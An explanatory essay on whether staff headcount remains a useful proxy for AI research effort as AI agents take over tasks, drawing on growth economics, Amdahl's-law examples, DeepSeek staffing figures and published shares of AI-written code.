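# Researcher headcount as a measure of AI research when AI agents do much of the work

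## Staff numbers as a measure of research effort

Researcher headcount is the number of people an organisation employs to do research. Analysts, economists and people who design international agreements use it as a proxy for the amount of AI research under way, which they cannot easily observe. Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the most capable level, keep their experiments and most details of their computing private. An outside analyst who wants to know how hard a lab is working on its next model can still learn roughly how many people work there, whom it has hired lately and what jobs it advertises. If the research staff has doubled in a year, the analyst infers that the lab is doing roughly twice as much research.

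### What the research staff do

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of frontier-lab staff and outside experts. It divides the core of the work into two jobs that overlap considerably. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve a share of the lab's computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs to prevent crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. People who raise money, rent hardware and run the offices count toward total headcount but not research staff.

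*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides a lab's research more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks. The category for operations covers monitoring training runs for problems, maintaining large clusters of chips and keeping the service to customers stable. An engineer who maintains the clusters may contribute a great deal to the next model without ever proposing an idea. Whether a headcount includes that engineer depends on how the person counting defines a researcher.

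AI agents now do some of this work. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, for instance by writing a program, running it, reading the error message and trying again. At the time of the workshop, Toner and colleagues saw the clearest gains in engineering tasks, especially coding.

Research effort is the thinking and execution that go into research, whether people or agents supply them. Research output is the resulting improvement in AI systems. Code, experiments and papers belong to a third category, activity, which is easy to log and easy to mistake for output. Toner and colleagues mention a frontier-lab employee who used internal AI tools to make about a thousand reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises), far more than he could have built alone. This activity leads to output only if training on the environments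 improves a model, which cannot be determined from the number of environments.

Counting staff is appealing because research output is hard to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking how much less computing a lab needs each year to reach a fixed test score. If the lab needs half as much, its efficiency has doubled. But this figure combines the effects of better algorithms, better data and larger training runs, and no one can calculate it properly without the lab's cooperation.

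### Why researchers became the unit

Governments have counted researchers for more than sixty years. They follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the seventh edition of a standard. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, drew up the standard with national experts at Frascati, Italy, in 1963. The manual defines researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge" and offers two ways to count them. Headcount is the number of individuals who contribute to research. Full-time equivalent, or FTE, divides the hours a person spends on research by the hours that person would conventionally work. A professor who spends two days of a five-day week on research therefore counts as one researcher by headcount and 0.4 by FTE. The OECD treats FTE as the main figure for comparing countries, and UNESCO's *Goal 9* uses it for a United Nations development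 indicator, researchers per million inhabitants.

By convention, one person can contribute at most one full-time equivalent (FTE) per year, regardless of their hours or tools. A researcher who directs twenty agents overnight therefore counts as one FTE, and the agents aren't counted because they aren't people. The OECD also assumes that every organisation performing research has at least one researcher, so a lab run entirely by agents would not fit its scheme.

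Economists arrived at the same unit from theory. In many models of growth, ideas come from people, so the number of people looking for ideas is the input. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from the relation

Ȧ/A = α × S

where Ȧ/A is the growth rate of whatever the research improves, S is the number of researchers, and α is research productivity, the growth that each researcher yields. If α were constant, anyone could predict growth by counting researchers. In fact it falls nearly everywhere they looked. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew at a steady 35 percent a year or so from 1971, which amounts to doubling every two years, but the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold. A unit of effort thus bought about an eighteenth of the growth it had bought at the start.

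Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of "researchers" by dividing the chip firms' research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If that wage were $1 million, for example, a lab that employed ten researchers at that wage and spent $90 million on computing would count as a hundred researchers. This matters when the literature is cited in favour of counting staff, because its best-known paper mostly measures spending. Their estimate of the fall in research productivity also depends on what counts as chip research, and ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold across the industry-wide definitions they tried.

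Headcount is also easy to collect. Chan and colleagues include it among fourteen possible measures of how far labs have automated their research, and point out that personnel departments already keep staff numbers by role and salary. Outsiders can gather some of this information from LinkedIn. Data on how a lab divides its computing between research, training and customers is more sensitive, so they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for it.

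Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, needed figures on staff and research computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for the years up to 2024, and the staff figures were easier to find. They had about one staff estimate a year for each lab from PitchBook, a commercial database, though PitchBook does not separate researchers from operations and product staff. For research computing, they had a press report that OpenAI in 2024 spent a third as much on it as on training. They applied that ratio to all four labs in all years and call the result "the coarsest of all our variables". Epoch AI uses the term "streetlighting" for forecasters' extrapolation of whatever is easiest to measure. Its examples are computing totals and benchmark scores, but headcount fits the description at least as well.

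### What the proxy takes for granted

Suppose one lab has 1,000 researchers and another has 500. An analyst who concludes that the larger lab does twice as much research is assuming that researchers at both labs are about equally productive, that they each have about the same computing power, and that both labs define "researcher" the same way. To compare a lab with its own past, the analyst must assume that none of these has changed.

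Counting staff treats researchers as equally productive, which was only ever an approximation. It failed over time in the chip industry, where the same rate of progress took more and more research effort. Adding people can also bring less than proportional gains because they duplicate one another's work, a possibility that Bloom and colleagues discuss but set aside in their main estimates. They measure effort by spending, which corrects for talent to the extent that weaker researchers earn less, whereas a headcount gives a top researcher and a novice the same weight.

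Computing per person matters because AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far labs can substitute chips for people and people for chips. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage by which labs raise their computing per employee when wages rise one percent relative to the price of computing. A value above 1 means that people and chips can largely replace each other, and a value below 1 means that each is of limited use without the other. Their baseline model gave 2.58. A second model, which counts the experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, gave −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. The 27 observations, from four firms, are too few to show which model is better.

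Staff numbers can mislead whether or not chips can replace people. If they can, a small staff may run a large research programme, and if they can't, a large staff that is short of chips may achieve little. In either case the analyst also needs to know about computing, which can change quickly. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that money pays for serving customers, but spending per employee still rose unless the staff also grew about ninetyfold.

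On the word "researcher", *A Cheat Sheet for Job Titles in the AI Ecosystem* (2025) says that one term can mean three different things at three different companies. Chan and colleagues would not count staff who build products on top of existing models, or business, marketing and legal staff. The OECD definitions do not follow the labs' own job titles. They class improving or developing software as work for researchers, but "preparing computer programs" as work for technicians. A research engineer could fit either category, so a statistician could reclassify hundreds of people whose work had not changed.

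### Small labs near the frontier

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, judge that it surpassed earlier benchmarks set by American companies. In December 2024 DeepSeek had about 160 staff and OpenAI about 2,000, according to Financial Times sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek 'clearly not interested' in scaling up*. Some of that gap comes from the sales and product staff that a large consumer business needs. But an analyst who went by headcount would have put DeepSeek at about a twelfth of OpenAI's size and had little reason to expect R1.

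AI agents can hardly explain this. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to research labour in any year before 2025, and consider that assumption doubtful only for 2024. Publication records don't suggest that DeepSeek's staff were exceptionally talented, either. The median DeepSeek author in Zegart and Johnston's data had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the median author listed on the safety report for OpenAI's o1 model, although citations are a poor guide to who can train a model.

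Computing power explains more. DeepSeek had few staff by the standards of its rivals, but Tom's Hardware puts its fleet at more than 50,000 Nvidia chips, or over 300 for each employee. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* describes job advertisements that promised recruits access to tens of thousands of these chips without usage limits.

Staff numbers were sometimes a poor guide to a lab's research even before AI agents did much of the work. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) found that OpenAI and DeepMind had a large research impact for their size, measured by citations per author, and that OpenAI had quickly caught up with Google's labs in the computing used for its models. The study also estimated that Anthropic, which emerged only in 2021, had by 2023 carried out the third-largest training run on record at the time. Many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI, and a headcount does not measure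 the know-how they brought.

DeepSeek also illustrates the problem with the label. The number of employees given below was reported by the Financial Times. The other figures come from Zegart and Johnston's study of the credits on DeepSeek's first five papers, from January 2024 to February 2025.

| Who counts as a DeepSeek researcher | Number |
|---|---|
| "Core contributors" to the R1 paper | 18 |
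| Authors of the V3 paper in research and engineering | 148 |
| All employees | about 160 |
| All contributors to the R1 paper | 194 |
| All authors of the V3 paper | 197 |
| Everyone with a credit on any of the five papers | 223 |

The paper on V3, the general-purpose model on which DeepSeek built R1, lists among its authors 30 data annotators, who label training examples, and 17 people in business and compliance. It lists more authors than DeepSeek's reported number of employees, so either the press estimate was low or the paper credits people who were not on the payroll when the newspaper's sources did their count. DeepSeek's papers also differ in which staff they credit as authors. The first paper thanked 53 people in annotation, business, compliance and design without making them authors, and 40 of them became authors of later papers. A count based on author lists would have recorded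 those 40 as new researchers, although they were already colleagues. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution counts 356 authors over seven papers, but a cumulative count can grow with each paper even if the lab does not.

Counts based on job advertisements depend just as much on job titles. *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026) reported that DeepSeek opened about 150 positions on September 8, 2026, all of them for engineers. A monitor who searched the advertisements for research posts would have found none, even though some of the engineers will work on the platform that the company's researchers use.

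Headcount was a loose proxy for research effort, but as long as people did all the thinking, it was fair to expect more research from a lab with more researchers and enough chips for them. *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports DeepSeek's June 2026 announcement that it wanted at least twice as many people, in core AI research as well as elsewhere, so the company presumably expected extra staff to add something.

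Agents alter the sum. For the case of an AI that can fully replace a human researcher, Whitfill and Wu write a lab's research labour as

L = H + AK/c

where H is the human staff, K the computing available for running AI models, A the quality of the algorithms and c the computing that one AI researcher needs. The second term is the number of AI researchers the lab can run, and it can grow while H stands still. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly measures the research input from computing in "researcher-equivalents", though it keeps some tasks for humans only. Headcount covers H and nothing else. Which of the proxy's assumptions, then, do agents break: similar productivity per person, similar computing per person, or a stable meaning of "researcher"?

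## What it means for output to decouple from headcount

Agents change how much one person gets done, which threatens the assumption that researchers are about equally productive more than any other. Output decouples from headcount when staff numbers no longer predict output as they did before. This can happen in three ways, some of which make headcount a less reliable proxy than others do.

One form of decoupling is a level shift, in which everyone's output rises by about the same factor. If researchers everywhere become twice as productive, a lab with 1,000 of them still does about twice as much research as a lab with 500, and a lab that hires 10 percent more people still gets about 10 percent more done. Headcount becomes misleading only in comparisons with the past, because 1,000 researchers now produce more research than 1,000 did a few years ago. An analyst who knows the factor can correct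 for it.

Divergence is harder to correct. It occurs when uplift, the ratio of a person's output with AI to their output without it, differs between labs. No single multiplier can then adjust every lab's headcount, and ranking labs by headcount may put them in the wrong order. Growth in one lab's headcount can still be a good sign that the lab is doing more research than before.

Output can also stop responding to headcount. A lab could double its research staff, or lose half of it, and its next model would turn out much the same. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the percentage change in an output that follows a one percent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. At an elasticity of 1, output rises in proportion to staff, while at an elasticity near 0,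 a few more or fewer people make almost no difference. Output can stop responding before headcount changes because, as Toner and colleagues point out, a lab could sideline employees well before it changes whom it hires and fires.

Whether agents bring divergence or loss of response depends mostly on whether research still contains work that only people can do.

### When some of the work still needs people

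Computer scientists have a rule, Amdahl's law, for a process in which only some parts get faster. Suppose a share *a* of a researcher's work goes *s* times faster with AI and the rest takes as long as before. A job that used to take one day now takes (1 − a) + a/s days, so each person's output rises by the factor

multiplier = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

The share *a* is measured against working time as it was before AI, and it can be much lower than the share of code that AI writes.

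Suppose Lab A has 1,000 researchers, and AI makes half of their work ten times faster. A job that used to take ten hours now takes 5.5, with five hours for the half that AI doesn't speed up and half an hour for the rest. That gives a multiplier of 1.82, so the lab does as much work as 1,818 researchers without AI. Infinitely fast agents would raise the multiplier only to 2, because the first half would still take five hours.

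Lab B has 300 researchers and has reorganised its work around agents, which make 95 percent of that work twenty times faster. Its multiplier is 10.3, so it does as much research as about 3,080 people would have done before the change. Lab B does about 1.7 times as much research as Lab A, which has more than three times as many researchers.

The ranking has reversed, but output in each lab still rises in proportion to staff, so long as each new person gets the same tools and enough computing. If Lab A hires 100 people, it gains the equivalent of 182, and if Lab B hires 30, it gains the equivalent of about 308. A monitor who ignored the 30 hires at the smaller lab would miss the larger expansion.

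The example is sensitive to *a*, the share of Lab B's work that AI speeds up. Lab B stays ahead of Lab A only while that share is above about 88 percent. At 85 percent, Lab B's multiplier drops to 5.2 and its effort to about 1,560 old-style researchers. That puts it behind Lab A, and few outsiders could tell whether the share is 85 percent or 95 percent.

Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. In practice a researcher whose experiments have become cheap may run more of them and spend less time thinking about each. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* allows for this. In its model, the most research that a lab could get from an unlimited supply of agents is

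staff × (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

where *h* is the share of research tasks that only people can do and σ is the ease with which more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, nothing makes up for anything, and the limit is the one in Amdahl's law: with 5 percent of tasks left to people, each person can do the work of 20. At the paper's baseline of 0.61, the same 5 percent gives a limit of more than 2,000. These are wildly different forecasts of how far research could speed up. In both of them, though, the limit is proportional to staff.

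### When agents can stand in for people

Now suppose that agents can do everything a researcher does, if perhaps less well. People and agents then simply add up, as in Whitfill and Wu's formula for a lab's research labour. The effect on headcount is easier to see if the sum is written per person. Let *n* agent-workdays accompany each human working day, an agent-workday being eight hours of running time by one agent, and let each be worth *w* human days. A lab with H researchers has total labour of

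H × (1 + wn)

If the lab hires one percent more people and its agents stay as they are, only the human part grows. People make up 1/(1 + wn) of the total, so the elasticity of total labour to staff is

1 / (1 + wn)

A lab with 1,000 researchers might run twenty agents beside each of them. If an agent's day is worth a twentieth of a person's, the agents double the lab's labour and the elasticity is one half. If an agent's day is worth half a person's, the lab has the labour of 11,000 researchers and the elasticity is one eleventh. Hiring 100 more people would then add 0.9 percent to the lab's research labour, and dismissing half the staff would remove less than 5 percent. The lab can easily find *n* by logging running time, but *w* is a judgement about quality, and the whole result depends on it.

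The formula holds only if the number of agents stays fixed when the staff grows. This assumption is reasonable when the computing budget limits how many agents a lab can run, because a new employee then shares the existing ones. It is wrong when supervision is the limit. If one person can direct at most twenty agents, each new researcher lets the lab run twenty more, and total labour again rises in proportion to staff. Directing agents would then be work that only people can do, and Amdahl's law would apply to the lab again.

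A real lab has both kinds of work, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models them together. Some tasks are only for people, others are open to both people and agents, and the lab assigns its people and agents to get the most research done. As long as the human-only tasks keep everybody busy, another researcher eases a shortage of human labour. Once there are more people than those tasks need, the surplus works alongside agents on the shared tasks, and another researcher adds one researcher's worth of labour to a very large total. The switch happens when the human-only share of tasks falls below people's share of total labour, which is again 1/(1 + wn).

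Agents by themselves don't make staff unimportant. For the lab with the labour of 11,000, the elasticity falls to one eleventh only when fewer than 9 percent of tasks are for people only. With ten times as much agent labour, that threshold would be about 1 percent. If a lab acquires many more agents while some of its work still needs people, the elasticity rises towards 1 because the lab is short of people.

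To estimate how quickly that core is shrinking, the paper uses the length of task that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. According to the evaluation nonprofit METR, this time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, the paper infers that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. Together, these figures imply that the human-only share of work falls by about 92 percent a year. At that rate, it would drop from half of a lab's tasks to 4 percent in twelve months.

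That is probably too fast. The calculation assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI, and it counts a task as automated if a model completes it half the time. Toner and colleagues point to "messy" tasks, which have vague specifications, depend on a lot of context or have no clear measure of success. Evaluations include few such tasks because clean ones are easier to write and grade.

### Which tasks fall under which case

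Toner and colleagues rank research tasks roughly by how hard they are to automate, starting with software and hardware engineering as the easiest, then conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. Agents can more easily stand in for people on the first two, because a lab can often check by machine whether a program runs or a training job has crashed, and it can give a hundred such jobs to a hundred agents. The last two have looked more like work that needs people, but Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for either, so there was also little evidence that AI couldn't do them.

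The elasticity of output with respect to headcount therefore differs between employees of the same lab. Where agents do the engineering, losing ten engineers might make no visible difference, but losing ten people who decide what to try next could set the lab back. A single figure for research staff doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

Whether AI does a step also depends on the steps around it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of necessary steps, which a firm assigns to people or to AI at the lowest cost. AI can carry out neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain, so a firm may lower its costs by giving AI a step that people do better, if that step lies in the middle of a chain. For example, an agent that writes and runs experiments might also choose which one to run next, even if a researcher would choose better. The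 gains depend on how the steps suited to AI are grouped as well as on how many there are, so two labs with the same tools and tasks could differ in uplift because they arrange their work differently. In the study's data, AI is more likely to carry out a step if it carries out the neighbouring ones, which is consistent with the model.

### The argument from human judgement

People who expect staff numbers to stay informative usually rely on human judgement. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

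1. Research needs judgement that AI can't supply, for example about which questions matter and what a surprising result means.
2. Nothing else makes up for a shortage of judgement, so it sets the pace once agents do the rest.
3. A lab's supply of judgement grows with the number of its researchers.
4. Labs depend on human judgement to a similar degree.

If the first three are true, research output in any one lab rises and falls with its headcount. Ranking labs by headcount also requires the fourth to be true.

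The experts at Toner and colleagues' workshop disagreed about whether AI can supply the judgement, not only about when. Some expected the work to follow Amdahl's law, with AI writing code and running experiments while people came up with whole research programmes. Others expected an "expanding pie", in which each round of automation reveals a new kind of contribution that only people can make. Researchers stay central in both cases. A third group expected AI to take over more and more of the work until it sped research up tenfold, then a hundredfold, with people's involvement dropping towards zero.

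The workshop also considered a version of that last picture in which AI automates more and more of the research, but the resulting improvements are too small to keep accelerating progress, and capabilities level off early. This possibility deserves more attention from people who count staff, because headcount could stop tracking research even while AI progress was slow. A monitor therefore can't infer from the absence of explosive progress that headcount is still a good proxy.

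The matter is hard to settle with evidence because each side can explain away the results. When models were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard, sceptics blamed limits in their general intelligence, while optimists blamed poor software tools. When models automate another group of tasks, optimists expect further progress, while sceptics reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison at Anthropic in which a 2026 model made better research decisions than people more than half the time, which counts against assuming that judgement will always require people.

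The argument that a shortage of judgement sets the pace of research has good support in theory. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies work in which the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each task, so one task done badly spoils the whole. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

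Suppose a researcher divides the day equally between three tasks, the quality of each is proportional to the time it gets, and the value of the day's work is the product of the three qualities. If a machine takes over one task and does it as well as the researcher did, the researcher can spend half the day on each of the other two instead of a third. Each of those improves by half, and the value of the work rises to 2.25 times the original. If the machine takes over a second task at the same quality, the researcher can spend the whole day on the last one, and the value reaches three times the original. If the machine takes over that task too, at the old quality, the value returns to its original level.

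The person doing the last task is now worth two thirds of the output. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up tasks one at a time, overstate how many people it will displace. This mechanism can also raise a lab's output by more than the time AI saves would suggest. Removing a third of the work gives a multiplier of only 1.5 under Amdahl's law.

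But the example depends on how good the machine is. If it did the last task three times as well as the researcher originally did, it would match a person who spent the whole day on that task, and the lab would lose nothing by handing the task over. A lab may also accept worse judgement to avoid interrupting the chain of tasks. Or, if it has enough chips, it can run all ten candidate experiments instead of relying on a researcher with good taste to pick the most promising one. Whitfill and Wu note the reverse, that researchers can save computing by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully.

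The weakest of the four premises is that judgement grows with the number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* mentions Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard models of economic growth add researchers together, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Hardly anyone in the field would believe that. If a lab with 1,000 researchers depends on 50 of them for its judgement, its headcount mostly measures the other 950, whose work is easier for agents to do.

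In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026) models laboratories in which one leader supplies the judgement and a team supplies the execution. The leader's attention is limited, so each addition to execution brings less output than the one before. AI does a growing share of the execution at a lower cost than people, so the laboratory takes on more execution but needs fewer people for each unit of it. The size of the team is the amount of execution multiplied by the share that people still carry out.

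Fourie proves that as AI improves, the team may grow at first, but once it starts shrinking, it never grows again. The table uses the model's formulas and Fourie's benchmark values to describe a lab in which AI could eventually do all the execution. AI costs a tenth as much per task as a person, and a 1 percent increase in execution raises output by 0.6 percent. Apart from the first column, the figures are multiples of the level before AI.

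| Share of execution done by AI | Amount of execution | Team members, without the leader | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 64 | 6.4 | 12 |
| 93% (largest team) | 88 | 6.5 | 15 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 | 28 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 | 32 |

Up to 93 percent, staff and output rise together, though output rises faster. After that, the team disappears while output doubles. An analyst who concluded from the shrinking team that research was shrinking too would get the direction wrong, which is worse than having no indicator. The growth in staff before the peak is also misleading, because it looks like evidence that AI doesn't replace researchers, yet in the model it comes from the same process that later removes them.

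If people must always do some minimum share of the execution (7.4 percent or more, at these values), the team never shrinks but grows towards a limit. Its long-run size is the human-only share multiplied by the scale of the lab, so staff numbers would still give some information about scale.

Across a range of plausible values, Fourie finds that a fully automatable team typically peaks in size when AI does 91 percent of the execution, with a 90 percent interval from 75 to 97. Fourie puts the peak in early 2027 if labs adopt AI as soon as it is capable, and in mid-2028 if adoption takes the usual time. If adoption stalls permanently somewhere between 80 and 100 percent, half of the simulations never reach a peak.

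There is little evidence for or against this so far. Fourie followed 2,279 leading investigators through 36,186 preprints and found that, up to December 2025, AI had no detectable effect on the number of authors per paper. Fourie treats this result as a baseline for a later test, since a survey of social scientists dated the surge in their use of coding agents to late December 2025. The data also come from academic science, where a laboratory often has one leader. A frontier lab has many leaders and can add more, so an early collapse in staff is less likely than the table suggests. Headcount would still be a poor measure of research, because only the people who direct the research would matter.

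Fourie notes that researchers may learn judgement by doing execution. A lab that stops hiring juniors might therefore lose nothing this year but be short of good leaders later. Counting junior staff as well as leaders could help an analyst predict future research, even after juniors have stopped mattering for current output.

Lab A and Lab B show what happens if labs depend on people to different degrees. Real labs may become more alike, because researchers take their methods with them when they change employers and many tools are sold publicly. But Toner and colleagues report that labs use new models in their own research before releasing them, and expect that a lab may hold its best model back for longer as automation becomes a competitive advantage. A lab with a stronger private model would have a higher uplift that outsiders couldn't see.

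Personnel records would not reveal it either. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI to get through documentation and routine debugging and spends the time saved on improving a tool. Almost none of this large change in the job would appear in the payroll. Gans starts from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. By Amdahl's law, each person could then produce up to ten times as much. Gans replies that the same automation could leave a smaller job for fewer people, depending on how much more of the product customers want at the lower price. Frontier labs are racing one another and probably want all the research they can get, which is a reason to keep researchers on. However, that doesn't make a researcher at one lab equivalent to a researcher at another.

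The argument from judgement therefore strongly supports tracking some of a lab's staff. It supports counting all of them only while judgement is spread fairly evenly through the lab, and it gives little support to rankings.

### Was computing the limit all along?

A rival view is that computing power, rather than people, has always limited AI research, and that headcount seemed to matter because the two grew together. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Because these rates are so similar, headcount would have predicted progress even if researchers had contributed nothing. If this view is right, headcount never drove output, so agents could not break that link, and headcount would fail as a proxy whenever staff and chips stopped growing at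 similar rates.

The extreme form of this view is hard to reconcile with what labs pay their researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab minimizes its costs, the elasticity of research effort to an input equals that input's share of spending. If a dollar spent on researchers bought more progress than a dollar spent on chips, the lab would move money from chips to researchers until the difference disappeared. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) similarly gives computing a weight of about two thirds.

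On those figures, even before agents arrived, 10 percent more researchers with no more chips would have increased research effort by about 3 percent, not the 10 percent that a simple headcount would suggest. Similarly, in the example of Lab A and Lab B, output rises in proportion to staff only if computing rises too. The shares reflect what labs believed about their inputs, and those beliefs may have been mistaken.

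Whitfill and Wu tested the question more directly, with the two models that gave 2.58 and −0.10 for the ease of replacing people with computing. Both models use the same history, but their estimates differ because they price different things. Between 2014 and 2024, the price of a unit of computing fell steeply relative to wages, and labs bought so much more computing that pay became a smaller share of their research spending. When buyers spend a growing share of their budget on something that is getting cheaper, they are using it in place of other things, which is why, under the first model, computing and people can replace each other.

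In the second model, the price of an experiment is the cost of a run close in size to the lab's largest training run. Those runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. If the price of computing halves while the largest run becomes ten times as big, an experiment costs five times as much. Experiments therefore became more expensive relative to researchers, yet labs spent a growing share of their money on them, which implies that labs can't easily replace experiments with more researchers. In this model, adding researchers or agents without adding experiments would achieve next to nothing.

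Neither estimate is solid. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing in another way, the first falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the conclusion from computing replacing people to computing depending on them. The second stays near or below zero in every check, but this is only limited reassurance because they assume a fixed one-third ratio of research to training computing, so the number of large experiments that each lab can run never changes in their data. They concede that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent.

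This test of how much researchers matter is also somewhat circular, because it relies on staff counts. Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers had stayed the same proportion of all employees. If labs hired sales and product staff faster than researchers after ChatGPT became popular, the counts overstate the growth in research labour. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings inconclusive and suggests an experiment that gives teams random amounts of labour and computing.

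Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* partly supports the rival view. It argues that much of the measured improvement in algorithms may come from better data, or from a handful of innovations that help mainly in very large training runs. A lab short of chips could not benefit much from such innovations, however many researchers it had. But even a real computing limit may be a long way off. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case in which computing and research labour depend on each other only mildly. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers, with no additional chips, would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. Headcount could become useless as a measure of AI research long before a lab got near that ceiling.

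### Limits on working in parallel

Besides chips and judgement, limits on parallel work could hold agents back. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that a research project can absorb only so much labour at any given time. Two teams that make the same discovery have achieved no more than one team would have. Some steps also have to wait for others. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test one improvement before starting the next round. In AI research, training runs take time, and researchers need to see the result of one before they can plan the next.

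Agents may be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with identical knowledge and share code and logs without months of onboarding, so Trammell expects that replacing people with agents could bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work at once. After that, further growth depends on better ways to divide the work and combine the results. Research can keep accelerating if those methods improve as fast as the number of agents grows. If they improve much more slowly, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

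How much headcount affects output depends on what the researchers do. Once a project has all the labour it can use, adding a researcher contributes as little as adding an agent, so output stops responding to headcount even though agents haven't replaced anyone. But if researchers divide up the work and keep agents from duplicating it, they help determine how much labour the project can use.

People may also be useful because they differ from one another. Trammell observes that copies of one model share the same biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. If so, an agent-workday would be worth less as the number of agents grew. Suppose a lab runs a hundred agents per researcher and values each at half a person. If *w* stays constant at one half, the elasticity of labour to staff is about 2 percent of what it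 would be without agents. If only the first ten agents per researcher add anything new, it is about 17 percent.

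## AI's share of the code

Outsiders can't easily judge what an agent's day of work is worth, but several companies publish the percentage of their code that AI writes. At Google it rose from 25 to 75 percent in eighteen months, and at Anthropic from almost nothing to more than 80 percent in about fifteen. These figures measure something narrower than the share of research that AI has taken over, and each company measures it differently.

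### What the percentage counts

A company can count code in lines, in commits (sets of changes that a programmer saves together) or in pull requests (proposals to add changes to a shared codebase). If AI writes 30 lines of every 100-line pull request a team submits, it writes 30 percent of the lines but assists with all of the pull requests. According to internal documents described in TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Meta wanted 55 percent of code changes in certain groups to be "agent-assisted" by the end of 2025. The team in the example could meet that target even though people wrote most of its code.

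AI's share also depends on which code is counted. Companies often count only merged code, meaning changes that programmers have accepted into the shared codebase. This leaves out scripts that someone runs once to test an idea or plot a result. The omission is serious for AI research because many experiments consist of such scripts.

AI's share of a company's new code can be much larger than its share of the whole codebase. If people wrote a company's first 100 million lines, and AI writes three quarters of the 10 million lines added the next year, AI has written 75 percent of the new code but only about 7 percent of the codebase. Google's figures are for new code, but ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* described the first of them as a share of the company's "internal source code", which would include everything that people wrote in earlier decades.

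Someone then has to determine which lines AI wrote. On GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers share their work, agents usually leave a marker on their changes. Amplifying (2026), which tracks these markers, counted 1.9 million public pull requests from Anthropic's Claude Code in one week of late November 2026. In a sample of 1,990 recent pull requests, 16.9 percent carried Claude Code's marker. The true share is probably higher, because many programmers combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it (a "squash merge"), which removes the marker.

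Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's memory. In a 2025 survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42 percent of their code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Respondents may also differ on whether to count a function that AI drafted.

Most companies still say that people review the code. Google, for example, says its engineers approve AI-generated code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated Claude reviewer at the company also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Where AI also reviews code, the share of code it writes understates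 how much of the programming it does.
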